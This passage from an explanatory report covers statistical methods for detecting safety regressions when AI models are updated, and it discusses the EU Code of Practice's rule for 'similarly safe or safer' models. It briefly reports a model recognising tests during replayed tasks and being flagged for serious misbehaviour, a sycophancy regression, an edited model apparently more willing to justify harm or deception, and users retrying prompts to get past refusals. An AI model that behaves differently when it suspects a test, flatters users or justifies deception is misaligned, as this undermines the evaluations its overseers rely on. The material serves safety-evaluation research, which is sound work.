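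The method also tests only one new reply. The older model wrote the earlier replies, so the test can't show whether a new model would gradually encourage a user to depend on it. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. That result is reassuring about average rates, but less so about long conversations, where OpenAI's tests later found a regression on self-harm.

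Williams and colleagues suggest using stratified sampling to estimate rare failures. The developer samples more conversations from risky groups, then weights the results to correct for the oversampling. Suppose a filter could pick out a group containing 1% of messages and 90% of the sexual content violations. Within that group, the violation rates would be 4.5% and 6.3% instead of 0.05% and 0.07%, and detecting the difference would take about 1,950 conversations per model instead of 185,000. The developer would still need an ordinary sample to look for failures outside the group.

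Outside researchers can't access OpenAI's conversations, but they can try the method on public ones. Williams and colleagues used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. With these conversations, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and in 64% of comparisons the simulation correctly identified which of two models would behave better.

Deployment simulation therefore assumes that future conversations will resemble the sampled ones and that the model behaves as it would in real use. A detector classified 5.1% of GPT-5.2's simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost all traditional tests. More recent results are less reassuring. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% in the original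 traffic. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The gap was about the same when OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model had shown such awareness.

### Grader error at very low rates

When violations are this rare, even a very accurate grader can produce more false flags than true ones. Suppose a grader catches every violation but also flags three in 10,000 safe replies. If the measured rates are 0.05% for the old model and 0.07% for the new one, the true rates are about 0.02% and 0.04%. The true rate has doubled, but the measured rate has risen by only 40%.

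The grader could also make the opposite error. If the new model's style led the grader to wrongly flag five safe replies in 10,000 instead of three, the same increase would be published even if safety hadn't changed. OpenAI acknowledges that its labels may have limited precision for rare behaviour.

If the grader misses half of each model's violations, both measured rates fall by half, and detecting the same relative change takes twice as many conversations.

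Reviewers can check the flagged replies with fairly little effort. With 200,000 conversations per model, they would have only about 240 to read for sexual content. Finding violations the grader missed is harder, because reviewers would have to search the very large number of replies it labeled safe.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A developer can also try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test of practical size. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that responses to the same prompt vary, so each prompt has its own failure probability. Most of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and a deployment with more prompts is likely to include even riskier ones.

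The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and other rare extremes. Jones and colleagues estimate the failure probability of every test prompt and convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). They fit a straight line through the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare such a score is, and extend the line. If Q(n) is the failure probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, the line implies

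−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that come from the fit. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. Then −ln Q falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third, when n grows tenfold. Two more steps of the same proportion give about 5% for one prompt in 10,000 and 13% for one in 100,000. The test contained no prompt nearly that risky.

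Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on several Claude models, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the risk from the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to forecast misuse across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. However, the average error for the riskiest prompt was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have been very far off.

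Forecasts this rough can help a developer decide whether to expect serious failures after release, but they detect regressions poorly. Even a doubling of the failure probability would be well within their usual error. The errors might partly cancel if both versions of the model answered the same prompts. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which Jones and colleagues forecast which of two sources of test prompts would produce the riskiest prompt. They were right 63% of the time, while always picking the more common answer would have been right 54% of the time. When the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79% of the time.

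For the riskiest prompts, the forecast relies on the straight line instead of data. The line is fitted to ten points, so a different sample of test prompts can change it considerably. Jones and colleagues also assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. This assumption fails if the test prompts come from a red-team set, or if users change their behaviour in response to the new model.

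### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

A user who gets a refusal can try again, so two models with the same failure rate on a single attempt can carry very different risks. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, a method for predicting the share of prompts on which a model fails at least once in many attempts.

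SABER assumes that the failure probabilities of different prompts follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Two numbers, α and β, determine its shape, and its mean is α/(α + β). The share of prompts with no failure after N independent attempts is then

Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + N)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. The table applies this formula to two invented models that both fail on 1% of single attempts. Model A has α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, so a few prompts carry most of the risk. Model B has α = 1 and β = 99, which spreads the risk more evenly. In the last column, every prompt has exactly the same risk.

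| Attempts per prompt | Model A | Model B | Same risk for every prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| 100 | 22% | 50% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 91% | over 99.9% |

A developer that replaced Model A with Model B would see no regression in an ordinary test with one response per prompt, however many prompts it used. But after a thousand attempts per prompt, Model B would have failed on more than twice as many prompts as Model A.

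Feng and colleagues estimate α and β from the number of failures on each prompt. For large numbers of attempts, their main version starts from the failure rate observed at n attempts and extends it to N:

predicted rate at N = 1 − (1 − rate at n) × (n/N)^α

If a model has failed on 60% of prompts after 100 attempts per prompt and α is 0.4, the predicted failure rate after 1,000 attempts per prompt is 84%. The method needs a tenth as many responses as measuring that rate directly.

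They tested it on 159 prompts with two models, three ways of varying the prompts and two graders. Predictions for 1,000 attempts, based on 100, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which treats each prompt's observed failure rate as its true rate, was off by 12.04 points. It underestimates the risk for prompts with no observed failures because it assumes they will never fail. A prompt with a true failure probability of 0.5% has a 61% chance of producing no failures in 100 attempts but is almost certain to produce at least one in 1,000 attempts.

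This accuracy applies only to the 159 prompts in the test. If the true rate is 75%, the choice of prompts alone gives the estimated rate for similar prompts a standard error of 3.4 points. If two models answer separate samples of that size, the rate must rise by about 12 points for a statistical test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

The models in these tests also failed often, with true rates after 1,000 attempts of 72% to 100%, so the results provide little evidence of the formula's accuracy on a model that rarely fails. For such a model, the formula would have to rely on the Beta distribution for much more of the missing data. Model A, for example, has no failures on 78% of its prompts after 100 attempts, and the formula predicts that about a fifth of those prompts will fail at least once in the next 900. If none of them ever failed, the failure rate would stay at about 22%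 instead of reaching 37%. A hundred attempts per prompt provide little evidence about which of these outcomes is right.

A regression in one harm category could also make a single Beta curve fit poorly, because the affected prompts would have much higher failure probabilities than the rest. A developer could fit each category separately, but each fit would use fewer prompts. When Feng and colleagues reduced the set from 159 prompts to 40, the average error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

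## Testing for regressions in changed answers and unknown subgroups

Any difference between the failure rates of two versions of a model comes from prompts on which one version fails and the other does not. A developer can therefore look for a regression among those prompts alone.

### McNemar's test on a small table

McNemar's test, which appeared in the CCDH comparison, dates from 1947. It can be illustrated with an invented example in which both versions of a model answer the same 1,000 prompts.

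| | New version safe | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version safe | 930 | 30 |
| Old version fails | 12 | 28 |

The old version fails on 40 prompts and the new one on 58. If the update had made no difference overall, the 42 changed results should split about evenly between better and worse. With b prompts on which only the new version fails and c on which only the old one does, the test statistic is

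(b − c)² / (b + c)

The test statistic here is 18²/42, or 7.7, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The exact p-value is 0.008. A test that used only the totals, 40 and 58, would give a p-value of 0.06.

The number of prompts needed depends on how often the results change. If a share d of all prompts change and the failure rate rises by Δ, a test with 80% power needs roughly

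n = 7.85 × d / Δ²

The table applies this to a rise from 2% to 4%.

| Share of results that change | Prompts needed | Changed results among them |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (every change is for the worse) | 390 | 8 |
| 4% | 785 | 31 |
| 5.8% (the versions' results are unrelated) | 1,140 | 67 |

The evidence comes from a few dozen prompts at most. If the developer could identify those prompts before grading, it would not need to grade the rest.

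### Grading only the disagreements

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) turns this into a procedure for approving updates to models that give short, definite answers, such as whether a review is positive or negative. The old and new versions process the same incoming data. If they give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, and nobody needs to find out which. Human reviewers look up the correct answer, or label, only when the versions disagree.

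The developer first chooses a tolerance, the largest increase in the error rate it would accept. If the versions disagree on at most 0.8% of inputs, for example, the error rate can't have risen by more than 0.8 percentage points, so the update meets a tolerance of one point without any labels. When labels are needed, reviewers label a random sample of the disagreements. The procedure weights each label in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so each one counts double if reviewers label half of the disagreements. It then calculates an interval for the change in the error rate. It certifies the update if the whole interval is below the tolerance, and raises an alarm if the whole interval is above zero.

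A certificate of "no regression" therefore means that the new version is worse by less than the tolerance, if at all, as in a non-inferiority test. If the true increase is half a point and the tolerance is one point, the developer could get either the certificate or the alarm, and either would be correct.

The number of labels needed grows with d²/ε², where d is the disagreement rate and ε the tolerance. Without using disagreements, it would grow with d/ε², so at a disagreement rate of 5% the method should in theory need about 20 times fewer labels. Balachandran proves that no other procedure can improve on this by more than constant and logarithmic factors. In experiments with a one-point tolerance, 56% of harmless updates needed no labels. The rest, which had too much disagreement to skip labelling, needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when reviewers labelled everything.

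A developer who checks an ordinary 5% test at five evenly spaced points, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14% chance of a false alarm. Balachandran instead uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true change, so the developer can check after every input and stop at any time. The intervals are wider than those of a test with a fixed number of inputs.

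This guarantee holds only if reviewers don't use the outcome to decide whether to label an input. They may use anything else they know about the input, including another AI model's opinion. If they label a disagreement because a user complained about the answer, the estimate becomes biased. Inaccurate opinions from the other model waste labels but do not invalidate the result.

A developer can also divide the permitted 5% chance of a false verdict among a long series of updates, so that the chance of any false verdict in the whole series stays below 5%. Regressions within the tolerance can still accumulate. With a one-point tolerance, ten approved updates could together raise the error rate by almost ten points.

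### What the power figures cover

Balachandran registered the pass marks before the main experiments, which replayed stored data through pairs of old and new classifiers. The procedure caught 651 of 660 regressions and raised no false alarms in 2,406 opportunities. Another experiment used small language models fine-tuned to classify text. For models with 1 to 1.4 billion parameters, the procedure had a power of 0.92 and raised no false alarms across 30 pairs of versions and 60 replays.

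These figures count only regressions of at least two percentage points, and only alarms within the first 5,000 inputs. All nine misses in the main experiments were regressions of 2.0 to 3.3 points. Balachandran damaged the classifiers in four ways. Three had a median effect of less than one point, so at least half of those cases did not count. The fourth had a median effect of 14 points, which almost any test would find. A two-point increase would double the failure rate of a model that fails 2% of the time, and the power figures provide no evidence about smaller increases.

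The language-model result is also imprecise. A power of 0.917 means the procedure missed one in every 12 regressions. If 24 of the 60 replays contained a large enough regression, the procedure caught 22 of them, and the 95% interval for its power runs from about 74% to 98%.

The larger obstacle for safety testing is that chatbots write free text. Two versions almost never give word-for-word identical replies, so somebody has to grade both replies to know whether they differ in safety. Balachandran explicitly excludes judged conversations like these. A developer could have an automatic grader mark every reply and send people only the prompts on which its two verdicts differ, but the guarantee would then cover the grader's verdicts and not actual harm. If the grader passed the old version's reply and wrongly passed a new kind of harmful reply from the new version, the verdicts would match and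 no person would see the prompt. The procedure fits a safety filter much better, since a filter either blocks a message or lets it through.

It can also test several known groups separately. In 72 trials with eight groups each, it found 89% of the regressions planted in single groups and wrongly flagged three groups.

### Updates that raise the average and break individual answers

Individual results often change even when an update is an improvement overall. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions with known answers. The table shows some of the updates that raised average accuracy.

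| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Old version's correct answers | Of these, wrong in the new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | +2.1 points | 1,245 | 365 (29%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 points | 1,196 | 31 (3%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | MMLU-Pro | +14.2 points | 880 | 217 (25%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH (competition mathematics) | +1.8 points | 449 | 248 (55%) |

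In the first row, a gain of 2.1 points on 3,000 questions means about 63 more correct answers overall. Qwen3 lost 365 correct answers, so it must have gained about 428. McNemar's test on these two counts gives a p-value of about 0.03, so the evidence of an overall improvement is fairly weak, even though more than a quarter of the results changed.

Some of these losses are probably due to chance. The models answered each MMLU-Pro question without reasoning first, and a model that rates two options almost equally may switch between them after any small change. The lost MMLU-Pro answers were concentrated among those the old version gave with little confidence. Xu and Wu's study of the GPT-5 series avoided this problem by asking each question 50 times.

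Sheng and Lu tried to predict which answers would break, using signals such as the new version's confidence and how far the update had shifted the probabilities of the words in a response. They scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen broken answer as riskier than a randomly chosen unbroken one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The new version's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. Shifts in probability more often helped on harder mathematics and programming, but not for every update. Combining signals rarely worked better than using the best one alone.

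Predictions also got worse in realistic conditions. On MMLU-Pro, confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 when tested only on questions the old version had answered correctly. In real use nobody knows which questions those are, and on all questions the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version. In the best of three cases, this repaired 29% of the broken answers and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In the other two, accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly.

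The study measured ability, and safety failures may be easier or harder to predict. But its results give developers no reason to think they can save money by retesting only the prompts that look risky. Retesting only the prompts that the old version passed would exaggerate the number of regressions. If a model fails on each of 1,000 prompts 5% of the time, it will pass about 950 of them in one run, then fail about 48 of those 950 in the next. A new version with the same behaviour would therefore appear to have about 48 regressions. The developer also needs to run the old version again to see how many results change without an update.

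### Looking for changes nobody listed

So far we have assumed that the developer knows which groups of prompts to compare. But a regression could affect a group that no one thought to score, as happened with sycophancy at OpenAI in April 2025. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for such changes.

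The researchers first sort a large collection of prompts into groups with similar subjects, and both versions answer every prompt. They then split each group into two sets. A language model reads 20 responses from each version to prompts in one set and writes a short description of how the versions differ. A second language model reads this description and individual responses to prompts in the other set. Without being told which version wrote each response, it scores how well the response matches the description of each version. The researchers accept the description if the scores distinguish the two versions better than chance, after correcting for the number of descriptions.

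Using separate prompts matters because a search for differences between two versions will always find some. In any 20 pairs of responses, for example, one version will happen to mention doctors more often or apologise less. Testing that difference on the same responses would be circular, but a chance difference should disappear on new prompts.

Pope and colleagues first tested the method on differences they had created. They told one copy of a model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Hindu or someone who wants power, and ran the search on prompts about other traits. They did this for 36 traits, four times each. In every run, at least one accepted description named the right trait, and on average 65% of the groups produced one.

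They then compared three models with altered versions of themselves. The table shows the average number of accepted descriptions over three runs.

| Alteration | Prompts on personality and values (135 groups) | Sentences to complete (50 groups) | Common misconceptions (15 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

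The edits to ten facts, such as where a person was living when he died, had the most worrying side effects. One of the new answers was Tirana, Albania's capital, and the edited model often brought up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union when asked about something else. It also seemed more likely to justify harm or deception. A conventional test, which measured only whether the model began its answer with "yes" or "no", showed almost no change. The model that had lost its knowledge of Harry Potter completed ordinary sentences less accurately, but this effect was mild and appeared almost only in that set of prompts.

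Most descriptions combine several differences, and the test checks only whether the whole text helps to tell the versions apart, so an accepted description may still contain errors. The finding about harm and deception comes from a summary of many descriptions, and Pope and colleagues did not test that summary separately. A developer that received such a warning would still have to write prompts on harm and deception and compare the versions directly, but the warning is cheap, at about nine cents per description.

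The method can miss changes. When the researchers told the model to oppose LGBTQ rights, the change showed up in only 10% of the groups, probably because the model tended not to play the part. Some other traits appeared only when a prompt touched on a related subject. Pope and colleagues also acknowledge that they examine typical responses and may miss rare or adversarial failures.

This last limit is serious in the self-harm example from the first section, where the failure rate rises from 2% to 6%. The new version's 20 sample responses have a 29% chance of containing no failures, which would leave the first model with no failure to describe. Even if the description were correct and the second model made no errors, the largest test in the study, with 200 responses from each version, would confirm the change only 66% of the time at a one-sided 5% level. A strict correction for testing 135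 descriptions lowers that to 9%. The search is good at finding broad, unexpected changes in character, but much worse at finding a narrow rise in a rare failure.

### The cost of searching

With ten unchanged categories, the chance of at least one false alarm was about 40%. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A Bonferroni correction lowers the p-value threshold for each category to 0.05/20 = 0.0025. At that threshold, detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 2,170 prompts per category.

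Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged categories, rather than the chance of even one false alarm. In the usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/20, the second with 0.05 × 2/20, and so on. The analyst then finds the last p-value below its threshold and flags that category and all those before it. Suppose the five smallest p-values are those in the table and the other 15 are above 0.05.

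| Category's rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |

Bonferroni flags one category and Benjamini–Hochberg flags four. Pope and colleagues used Benjamini–Hochberg, and the choice mattered for the model without Harry Potter. With 50 descriptions and 400 responses, Bonferroni would have required a score of about 0.589, where guessing scores 0.5. The accepted descriptions averaged 0.588, so Bonferroni would probably have rejected about half of them.

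This leniency suits a search whose findings will be tested further, since one false lead among 20 adds little work. But it helps mainly when several categories have changed. If self-harm is the only category that got worse, its p-value must usually still be below 0.0025 or not far above it. The narrow regression that averages hide is therefore almost as hard to detect as under Bonferroni.

In *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) reject this approach. They argue that the multiple comparisons problem "can disappear entirely" if analysts use a hierarchical model. A classical correction widens each estimate's interval without moving the estimate, while a hierarchical model reduces false alarms by shrinking the estimates toward each other. Gelman and colleagues say this also makes the estimates more efficient, especially when the groups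 differ little, which is when false alarms are the greatest concern.

The argument is strong when the groups are similar, but it has a drawback when one of them is a true outlier, as in the earlier example of a four-point rise in self-harm failures. The table adds a Bonferroni correction for 20 categories to the case with a standard error of 1.5 points.

| Method | Estimated change | 95% interval |
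|---|---|---|
| No correction | +4.0 | +1.1 to +6.9 |
| Bonferroni | +4.0 | −0.5 to +8.5 |
| Hierarchical model | +1.5 | −0.6 to +3.6 |

Neither Bonferroni nor the hierarchical model establishes a regression. But if the failure rate really rose by four points, the Bonferroni interval includes the true increase and the hierarchical interval excludes it. Someone reading the Bonferroni result would know that a serious regression was possible and that the test was too small to confirm or rule it out, while someone reading the hierarchical result would conclude that any regression was probably modest. If the four points were mostly noise, the hierarchical estimate would be better. We can't tell which is true from this category's data alone.

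### Subgroups too small to audit

No correction can make up for a lack of data, and dividing data more finely quickly leaves too little in each group. Medical researchers face this problem when they check whether a model that predicts illness works equally well for all patients. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) built such an audit in *KAISEN* and tested it on artificial patient records, so that they knew where the real disparities were. They divided patients into 78 subgroups by characteristics such as income, race and insurance, and by some combinations of these.

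They estimate that detecting a five-point difference in error rates with 80% power takes about 8,000 patients per subgroup. None of the 78 subgroups had that many. The median was 308 and the smallest had 30. The target should be somewhat higher, because their own simulation gives only 73% power with 8,000 patients, which implies that 80% would take about 9,500. The number is so large partly because the rate at which the model misses the disease can be measured only in patients who have it.

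In an audit of such small groups, statistical significance depends more on group size than on fairness. The largest gap in error rates between age groups averaged 11 points but was not significant for any of the 16 diseases, because the test could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more. The gap between racial groups was 27 points and was significant for 11 diseases. The gap between patients with and without secure access to food was only 19 points, but it was significant for all 16 because even the smaller of those two groups had far more cases. Roy and colleagues therefore report the minimum detectable effect beside every gap. Similarly, OpenAI's August table flagged a decline in a large category but could not have flagged a similar one in the smaller extremism category.

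In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Adu Bonsu (2026) compared two models that predict deaths in intensive care, using a test set of about 50,000 admissions from real hospital records. Of 156 subgroups, 57 were large enough for adequate statistical power. These included 75% of the groups defined by one characteristic, such as an age range, 31% of those defined by two, and none of those defined by three. No subgroup met the full criteria for high priority, even before correction for multiple tests, but Adu Bonsu warns against reading this as evidence that the models agree.

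A chatbot developer would soon be in the same position. Suppose it has 11,400 prompts, enough to detect a doubling of the failure rate from 2% to 4% in each of ten harm categories. If it divides each category by five languages and three age groups, it has 150 subgroups of 76 prompts each. In each subgroup, the failure rate would have to rise from 2% to about 14% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

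### More prompts where harm is gravest

Developers can at least decide where their tests should be most sensitive. Most of the calculations so far gave every category the same number of prompts, which makes sense only if a failure is equally bad in all of them. Balachandran also divides the permitted error equally among groups and leaves open how best to allocate it.

Survey statisticians have a standard answer. To estimate a total in which failures in some categories count more than in others, the most precise allocation gives each category prompts in proportion to

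h × √[p(1 − p)]

where h is the weight of one failure and p is the failure rate. Suppose ten categories all have a failure rate of 2%, the developer can afford 2,000 prompts, and it considers a failure on self-harm five times as bad as any other. Self-harm then gets about 714 prompts and each of the others about 143.

| | 200 prompts in every category | 714 for self-harm, 143 for each other |
|---|---|---|
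| Power to detect a tripling in self-harm | 54% | 97% |
| Power to detect a tripling in another category | 54% | 41% |
| Lowest new rate detectable in self-harm | 8% | 4.7% |
| Lowest new rate detectable in another category | 8% | 9.7% |

The gain for self-harm is much larger than the loss for any other single category, though there are nine others. The formula also allocates few prompts to rare catastrophic failures. If a model helps with biological weapons on 0.02% of prompts, a failure there must count ten times as much as one in a category with a 2% failure rate for the two categories to be allocated the same number of prompts. Even that number would be far too small to measure a rate of 0.02%.

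A developer can instead choose the smallest increase it needs to detect in each category and set the number of prompts accordingly. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3,820 prompts, and detecting a rise from 2% to 6% takes 373. Testing for the smaller rise in the self-harm category and the larger one in the nine others requires about 7,200 prompts per model, compared with 38,200 to test for the smaller rise in all ten.

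Severity can also guide which subgroups to investigate first. Adu Bonsu ranks patient groups by an index that combines the gap between two models with the group's death rate. In simulations with one planted problem group, this index ranked the group first 74.6% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the gap alone. Such an index will do well if the planted group has a high death rate, so the result doesn't show how it would perform when the worst disagreement is among low-risk patients. On the real data, the index's ranking had almost no correlation (0.03) with the size of the gaps in a separate set of patients, which suggests that much of the order was noise.

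Testing in two stages lets a developer look for regressions without guessing in advance which categories have them. A developer with 2,000 prompts first uses 100 in each of ten categories. It then divides the other 1,000 among the categories in which the new version had at least three more failures than the old one. Suppose the self-harm failure rate has risen from 2% to 6% and nothing else has changed. Self-harm has about a 70% chance of being selected for the second stage, and each unchanged category has about a 10% chance. If the second stage uses only new prompts, the developer needs to correct for multiple comparisons only across the one or two categories still being tested. The chance of confirming the regression is then about 58%, compared with about 23% if the developer used 200 prompts in every category and corrected for all ten.

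## The European rule for models that are "similarly safe or safer"

If a developer can show that a new model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed, it has a good case for testing the new one less. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, includes a rule of this kind. The Code is voluntary and gives developers a way to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories, but Meta had not signed.

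### The conditions and what they waive

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available in an online copy from the Future of Life Institute, covers systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that could come from the most capable models. Every signatory must assess four of them: loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. Self-harm is not on that list, although developers must consider public mental health and radicalising content when they look for further risks.

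A developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" for one of these risks if it meets certain conditions when compared with a "safe reference model". The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model's scores on light-weight benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities must be "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference, though the developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. There must also be "no known differences" in capabilities, propensities or safety mitigations that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think that it has risen.

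A developer that meets these conditions doesn't have to get independent outside evaluators to test the model for that risk before release, or give evaluators free access to it afterwards. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety report. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can skip the six-monthly report updates that the Code otherwise requires for a developer's most capable models.

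Campos explains the rule's purpose with an example. If Anthropic trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, it can concentrate on showing that Opus, the largest, is safe, and then has little left to do for the other two if it gives them similar safeguards. This is sensible, since a smaller model of the same family can usually do less harm. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a comment on the third draft of the Code, also welcomed the effort to avoid duplicate work on models derived from others.

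The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so a developer that updated a model every month and tested each version fully would hardly ever finish testing. The developer might also postpone updates that make the model safer. The think tank interface, however, argued before the final draft that outside assessment should be the default. Its *Position Statement* would have exempted only developers that could not find a qualified assessor in a four-week search.

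### What the wording accepts as proof

The benchmarks in the rule measure what a model can do, not its failure rates, and a lower score counts as safer. If a new version has the same knowledge of pathogens as the old one but refuses fewer dangerous requests, its benchmark scores will be the same. Only the condition about known differences would reveal the problem, and a developer that has not measured refusals well may not know of any difference.

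The phrase "negligible margin of error" could mean that two scores count as equal if they differ by less than the margin of error, or that the margin of error itself must be negligible. Suppose a reference model answers 80 of 200 questions about dangerous biology correctly (40%) and a new model answers 88 (44%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 6 points lower to 14 points higher. A developer could call these scores equal under the first reading but not the second, because the margin of error is almost ten points. Reducing it to two points would take about 4,600 questions per model, too many for a light-weight benchmark.

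The stricter reading fits the text better. The Code also requires developers to allow for measurement errors with a "sufficiently wide safety margin", so more uncertainty should make the rule harder to satisfy. However, the Code doesn't specify how small a difference must be to count as negligible or which statistical test to use.

The Code's general standard for evaluations is "high scientific and technical rigour", which requires results to be accurate in the test setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible. The glossary gives "large enough sample sizes" and measuring statistical significance and power as examples of how developers may demonstrate accuracy, but it sets no minimum. The rule on similar models refers to the measure that contains this standard, but the details are in an appendix that describes the tests in a full assessment, so a developer could dispute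 how strictly they apply to light-weight benchmarks.

Adding more questions would not help if they did not measure the relevant risks. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bench-2-CoP* that established benchmarks were not designed to measure the systemic risks the Code covers.

### Testing for non-inferiority

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that two versions are equally safe, and a small sample rarely provides enough evidence to reject it. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the new version is worse by at least a stated margin, so the developer has to collect enough evidence to reject that. To do this, the developer calculates the 95% confidence interval for the increase in the failure rate and checks that the upper end is below the margin. This is equivalent to a one-sided test at the 2.5% level.

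If both versions have a true failure rate p and the margin is M, the number of prompts that each version must answer is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2p(1 − p) / M²

For 80% power, z₁ and z₂ have the same values as before. With a failure rate of 5% and a margin of two percentage points, the required sample size is 7.85 × 0.095 / 0.0004, or about 1,860 prompts per version. The table shows the approximate chance that a new version passes each kind of test when the old version's true failure rate is 5%.

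| New version's true failure rate | No significant increase, 200 prompts | Non-inferior, 200 prompts | No significant increase, 1,860 prompts | Non-inferior, 1,860 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97.5% | 15% | 97.5% | 80% |
| 7% | 87% | 2.5% | 27% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 52% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

With 200 prompts, a version that fails twice as often as the old one has an even chance of showing no significant increase in failures. The same small sample makes the non-inferiority test very hard to pass, even for a version that hasn't changed. A developer that wants to pass therefore has a reason to use more prompts under the non-inferiority test, but fewer under the significance test or the HiBayES rule that checks whether intervals overlap.

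OpenAI's August comparison on extremism, which probably used 53 prompts, would not pass a non-inferiority test with a two-point margin, because the upper end of its interval was about 14 points. Even if neither model had any failures, an interval based on Wilson's method would extend to almost 7 points.

Halving the margin to one percentage point quadruples the required number of prompts to about 7,460. If both versions answer the same prompts and their results have a correlation of 0.5, a paired comparison halves the original 1,860 to about 930. If the new version's true failure rate is 4% rather than 5%, about 750 prompts are enough without pairing.

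### How medicine chooses the margin

Medical researchers use non-inferiority trials when a new treatment is cheaper or easier to take than the standard one, and giving patients a placebo would be unethical. In the US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance on these trials, researchers first make a cautious estimate of how much the standard treatment helps, usually from older trials against placebo. They then decide how much of that benefit patients could acceptably lose.

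In an invented example, a standard drug reduced deaths by five percentage points in earlier trials, with a 95% interval from four to six. Researchers would cautiously assume a benefit of four points. If doctors insisted that the new drug keep at least half of that benefit, the margin would be two points. Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results, because afterwards they could choose one that the new drug meets.

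Requiring a new AI model to keep only half of the safeguards' benefit would be far too lenient. Suppose a model without safeguards fails on 60% of dangerous requests and the old version, with safeguards, fails on 5%. The safeguards prevent failures on 55% of requests, so a new version could fail on 32.5% and still keep half of that benefit.

A better starting point is the amount of additional harm that would be acceptable. If users send a million such requests a month, a margin of two points allows up to 20,000 more unsafe responses. The margin also has to suit the category, because two points would raise a failure rate of 5% to 7%, a 40% increase, but would raise a rate of 0.1% to 2.1%, which is 21 times the old rate. Ruling out a doubling from 0.1% would take about 15,700 prompts per version.

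A careless medical trial can make a worse treatment look acceptable. If many patients in both groups don't take their tablets, the two groups' results become more alike. An AI grader that misses failures has a similar effect. Suppose two models have true failure rates of 5% and 9%, but the grader catches only 40% of failures. The measured rates would be 2% and 3.6%, so the difference would shrink from four points to 1.6, which is within a two-point margin. A larger sample wouldn't correct this error, because it would only measure the same 1.6-point difference more precisely.

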